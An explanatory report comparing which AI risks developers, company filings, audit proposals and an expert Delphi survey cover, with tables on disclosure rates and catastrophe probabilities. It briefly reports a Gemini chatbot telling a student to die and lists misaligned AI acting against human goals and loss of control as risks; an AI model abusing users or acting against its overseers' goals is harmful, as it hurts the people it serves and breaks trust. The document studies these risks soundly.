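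This doesn't mean that developers don't test for weapons or loss of control, because each team studied a different part of the testing that goes on. Prandi and colleagues chose six widely known benchmarks and left out specialist tests, including SecureBio, a biology test that they list both OpenAI and Anthropic as using. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from groups such as METR. Reuel and colleagues excluded such evaluations too, as outside their subject.

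The 2025 figures are also a poor guide to how companies judge the newest models. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed its critical threshold for cyberattacks, which 31 exam-style questions could not have settled. Specialist testing for such decisions can close the gap for cyberattacks, but the gap in public benchmarks remains. Prandi and colleagues' results would not cover jobs or emissions in any case, because none of the 22 abilities and tendencies they used concerns either.

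### What companies tell the public and investors

General-purpose AI developers emphasise different risks when they write for a wider audience than they do in their safety frameworks. Of the developers in Saeri and colleagues' sample of large companies, 85% publicly acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment (AI acting against human goals). This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from their frameworks. The sample includes only publicly traded companies, so it omits several developers of the most capable models.

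Saeri and colleagues found that 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risks, and they estimate that the figure is 62% for the largest 1,000. Five risks account for more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Almost no company mentioned concentrated power. The team used a lenient coding rule, so a stricter rule would have produced fewer acknowledgements and more companies with none.

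Acknowledging a risk is more useful before it causes harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether companies acknowledge risks that early, using their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Companies must describe "material" risks in these filings, those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misstatements. The team collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of the incidents.

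Two language models assigned MIT subdomains to the incidents and to the risks in the filings. The main model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The team then kept the 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed reports both before and after the incident, and checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

| Did the company disclose the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
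|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of harm in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet disclosed no matching risk before or afterwards.

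Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include security weaknesses, false information and unreliable performance. They did so for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms: pollution of the information ecosystem (3.2), disinformation and surveillance (4.1), and concentrated power (6.1). They did not disclose the relevant risk for any of the 65 incidents in subdomain 3.2.

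This result could arise by chance if companies disclosed a few familiar risks regardless of which incidents they had. To check, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. Companies had actually disclosed 62% of system failures and 1% of social system harms in advance, compared with 54% and 29% in the shuffled data. The gap also appears within single companies. Microsoft, for example, had disclosed 60% of its system failures in advance and none of its social system harms.

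Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to whether the people harmed can cost a company money. Someone who suffers discrimination can complain, sue or stop using the product, all of which may do so. Damage to a country's shared information affects everybody, so hardly anyone has a claim. This explanation fits most of the evidence, including the change over time. Companies failed to disclose 85% of incidents involving stereotyping or toxic content before 2024 and only 3% since, while the figure for social system harms fell only from 99% to 96%. But the team had data only on what companies disclosed, not on what each incident cost, so their explanation is an inference.

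US federal documents almost never mention devalued human work (6.3), and none covers it in detail, yet it is among the best disclosed risks in company filings. The subdomain includes AI that reproduces people's art, music and writing. An artist or publisher can sue a company over copying, while a worker whose whole occupation slowly loses value has no obvious defendant. A high score for 6.3 in these filings therefore doesn't mean that companies are warning about mass unemployment.

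There are several reasons to treat the 50% figure with care. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The study excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the team linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The matching is also lenient, because almost half of the valid matches rely on a general sentence about a company's AI as a whole. If any disclosed AI harm counted as a match, though, the share of incidents that companies never disclosed would fall to 26%. The gap for social system harms is so wide that it would probably remain if these choices were different.

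Incident databases depend largely on news coverage, and each entry must describe an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. Journalists can report that a chatbot abused a student or that a car crashed. If AI reduced wages across an economy over ten years, the databases might contain a few stories about particular employers, but they would miss most of the harm.

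## Why some risks are left out, and how serious they are

Coggins and colleagues report that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Slow changes such as falling wages fit these criteria about as badly as they fit an incident database. Meta reportedly influenced the criteria, which may partly explain why companies' lists of risks look so similar.

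### Two harms against OpenAI's five criteria

To meet OpenAI's criteria, a risk must have a believable route from an AI model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to test for the ability behind it. The harm must be very large, and AI must make possible something that people couldn't already do. The harm must also either happen at once or be impossible to repair. An engineered pandemic fits well because testers can question a model about pathogens, few people could make one without help, and the deaths would be irreversible.

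Mass job loss and the gradual loss of a common set of facts fit less well. OpenAI's labels leave room for judgement, so another reader might fill in some of these cells differently.

| Criterion | Mass job loss | Decay of shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Meets it | Meets it |
| Measurable | Partly: testers can measure a model's skill at a job, but not whether employers will replace people | Mostly fails: testing one model doesn't show what millions of people will come to believe |
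| Severe | Meets it if losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars | Unclear: OpenAI counts deaths, injuries and money |
| Net new | Doubtful: machines have replaced workers before, though perhaps not on this scale | Doubtful: social media already divided audiences |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Fails: it is slow, and governments can compensate workers | Slow, but possibly irreversible |

Job loss could easily be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If four million people who each earned $50,000 spent a year out of work, they would lose $200 billion in wages. But these losses would build up over months or years, one employer at a time, and a government could replace some of the income or pay for retraining. The last criterion therefore excludes job loss even when it costs as much as a cyberattack that OpenAI would track.

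The decay of shared information isn't excluded just because it is slow. A slow harm still qualifies if nobody can repair it, and lost trust may be very hard to rebuild. Measuring the harm is a bigger obstacle, because it depends not only on whether a model gives false or one-sided answers, which OpenAI can test, but also on how many people use the model, what else they read and whom they trust. The definition of severe harm also has no unit for this kind of damage.

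### Can gradual harms be catastrophic?

Coggins and colleagues think OpenAI should change its criteria. Citing the philosophers Adam Bales and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, they argue that an AI ability can lead to severe harm even if it isn't measurable or net new, and is neither instantaneous nor irremediable. They add, again citing both philosophers, that AI risks can interact in catastrophic ways. For example, people who lose their jobs to AI might become easier targets for disinformation while the owners of AI systems gain more political influence. A company that checks each risk separately could miss the combination.

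The objection is convincing about severity, since a loss of $200 billion is the same size whether it takes a day or three years. Speed still matters because people have time to respond to a slow harm. That only helps if somebody does respond, and American federal documents on AI rarely deal with job loss.

It is less clear that gradual harms belong in a safety framework, because a threshold only helps if the company can do something useful once a model crosses it. A company can block dangerous answers about biological weapons and leave the rest of the model useful, but the ability that causes job loss is the one customers are paying for. The company could refuse to release the model, but a competitor might then sell a similar one. More realistically, the company could measure which jobs its models are taking over and publish the results, which would give governments some warning without a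 threshold.

### The case for a narrow scope

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw a boundary around what outsiders can check at a company. They propose that independent auditors get secure access to confidential information and use it to verify the company's claims about safety. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
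- unintended behaviour by AI systems, such as errors that harm users or other people;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data;
- "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI or AI that facilitates self-harm.

None of their examples concerns unemployment, inequality or emissions. Auditors would compare a company's practices with its own policies, the regulations that apply to it and the best practice in its industry. That works for information security, where they can look for particular protections. It would be much harder for employment, because there is no accepted standard for how many jobs a company's models may displace.

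But Brundage and colleagues draw the boundary wider than most safety frameworks do. A developer has a lot of influence over whether its chatbot gives false medical information or encourages emotional dependence. If companies left out only what they can't control, we would expect their frameworks to cover these harms.

OpenAI answers that the Preparedness Framework is only one part of its "safety stack". Its tests of o3 and o4-mini partly support this, since they covered bias and hallucinations, among other things. But Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework has no "risk-specific safeguard guidelines" for risks outside its priorities. If a new model were more biased than the last one, OpenAI could fix it, but the framework doesn't commit the company to any particular response.

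Other parts of the stack may also take effect only after someone has been hurt. Coggins and colleagues cite an ABC News report that OpenAI would add parental controls to ChatGPT after a teenager's suicide. A single death is far below the framework's threshold of thousands, so a company needs some other process to catch such harms early. Outsiders could more easily judge those processes if developers reported more, but Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. The rest of the stack offers little reassurance about jobs and emissions, which the o3 and o4-mini tests left out.

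### Available tools and commercial interests

Companies may also choose risks for reasons that don't appear in their criteria. They may cover the risks they can already handle with their safety testers, security teams and ways to block dangerous requests. They also have commercial reasons to avoid some subjects. Setting limits on their own market power or on job losses would restrict their business, while they can prevent a catastrophic cyberattack and keep selling their models.

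Policymakers seem to favour familiar problems too. The trade publication TechTarget argues that cyberattacks and weapons fit existing regulatory and national security frameworks, and that it is easier to decide who is responsible for them, whereas no one is clearly responsible for labour disruption or concentrated power. Its example is a Trump administration executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models. The order followed reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed.

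These explanations are hard to separate because they mostly predict the same omissions. Job loss, for example, is slow, difficult to test for and commercially awkward. Environmental harm is a slightly better test case because developers can measure their electricity use, so a lack of tools doesn't explain the omission very well. But the harm is gradual and disclosure could be embarrassing, so the other two explanations remain possible.

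American officials and legislators who write about AI don't sell it, yet they also rarely cover jobs or emissions. This is some evidence against a purely commercial explanation and fits the explanation based on tools and responsibilities better, although companies may influence what officials write. On the other hand, OpenAI included manipulation again after regulators had named it.

A sudden seizure of power with the help of AI would be a more revealing case. It could be quick, severe and nearly impossible to reverse, so OpenAI's speed criterion wouldn't exclude it. If companies added this risk once researchers had a good test for the abilities involved, that would support the view that measurement had been the obstacle. If they still left it out, commercial or political interests would become a more likely explanation. Internal records would also help show whether OpenAI scored a long list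 of risks against its criteria or wrote the criteria to suit risks it was already tracking.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Leaving out a risk is easier to defend if the risk is small. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 risks on the MIT list. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

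Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Business as usual includes the safety frameworks that companies already follow, so the ratings for weapons and cyberattacks in that scenario describe the risk that experts think remains despite these frameworks.

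A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in one of several other areas. The full scale, published by the research group MIT FutureTech, has ten areas of harm and includes a "global breakdown of truth and trust", so it covers the decay of shared information, which OpenAI's definition does not. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any type reached.

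The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (7.2) | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (4.2) | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power (6.1) | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (6.4) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
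| False or misleading information (3.1) | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

The 7% figure for false information comes from the trade site PPC Land, and the other figures come from the study's text. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't measure whether the experts are right. Several intervals overlap, so the exact order of the risks isn't reliable.

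Experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Three of these five belong to domain 6, which company frameworks barely cover. The experts evidently did not consider the omitted risks minor. However, the difference between 11% for unemployment and 9% for misaligned AI is too small to mean much.

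Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentrated power at 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and surveillance at 22.1%. The loss of shared reality tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. These answers may allow a fairer comparison than the probability ratings, because every expert chose from all 24 risks but rated probabilities only for risks in their own field.

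They may have been especially worried about those fields. Only 34 panel members had expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in lack of transparency. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than other experts, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. About 79% of the experts whose region is known came from Europe or North America. But only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the panel's judgement is largely independent of the companies whose choices it casts doubt on.

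The $100 billion threshold makes some of the probabilities less alarming than they first appear. Two million people each losing a $50,000 salary for one year would meet it, as would a million deaths or human extinction. The researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. A defender of narrow frameworks could accept all the experts' figures and still argue that the worst biological attack would be far worse than the worst recession. The study can't settle that because it treats all harm above the threshold as equally severe.

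It is also unclear how much of the risk comes from AI. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Slattery's (2026) post announcing the results, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered every source of risk. If they wouldn't, experts might be attributing to AI some disasters that could happen without it. This matters for OpenAI's choices because its "net new" criterion is meant to exclude harms that people could already cause.

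Even if the experts are right about the size of the omitted risks, developers may not be able to do much about some of them. The panel gave general-purpose developers high responsibility for nearly all 24 risks, but Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards on a model can't solve problems that come from market structure or the distribution of wealth. They cite the argument that ordinary people have some power because economies and governments need their work and consent, and that they could lose that power as AI replaces them. Competition policy and worker protections would address these problems more directly than a safety team could.

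### Weighting OpenAI's coverage by risk

The experts' ratings also make it possible to give more serious risks more weight in OpenAI's coverage share. The calculation below is only an illustration. It uses the coding by Coggins and colleagues, in which OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers 3 of the 24 subdomains, or 12.5%:

**weighted coverage = sum of the probabilities for covered risks ÷ sum of the probabilities for all 24 risks**

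The covered risks are dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and governance failure (about 14%), which add up to 56.5%. The percentages for five other risks add up to 81.4%. These are concentrated power, competitive dynamics and false information, whose values are in the table, along with environmental harm (about 17%, according to PPC Land) and misaligned AI (about 17%).

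The other 16 risks must fall within certain limits. Ten are between 10% and 21%, and six are between 5% and 10%. Together they add between 130 and 270, so the total for all 24 risks is between about 268 and 408:

- highest weighted coverage: 56.5 ÷ 268 = 21%
- lowest weighted coverage: 56.5 ÷ 408 = 14%

If the ten higher risks averaged 13% and the six lower ones 8%, OpenAI's coverage weighted by severity would be about 18%. That is somewhat better than the 12.5% it gets when all risks count equally, because its three risks include the two that experts considered most likely to be catastrophic. It is still a small part of the total, since the experts' probabilities differ by a factor of about four at most and three risks therefore can't add up to more than the other 21.

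The result depends more on which risks count as covered than on how they are weighted. The range falls to 10–16% if governance failure is left out, since OpenAI covers it only through its test for AI self-improvement. The range rises to 18–27% if misaligned AI is added, since OpenAI has since set exploratory tiers for it.

The calculation probably overstates OpenAI's share, because dangerous capabilities overlap with weapons and cyberattacks, so some of the same danger counts twice. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities into one overall figure for this reason. The calculation here uses them only as weights, so 18% is not the chance of anything happening. The weights also treat every catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic would be ten times worse than a $100 billion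 loss should give weapons more weight, and would get a higher share for OpenAI.
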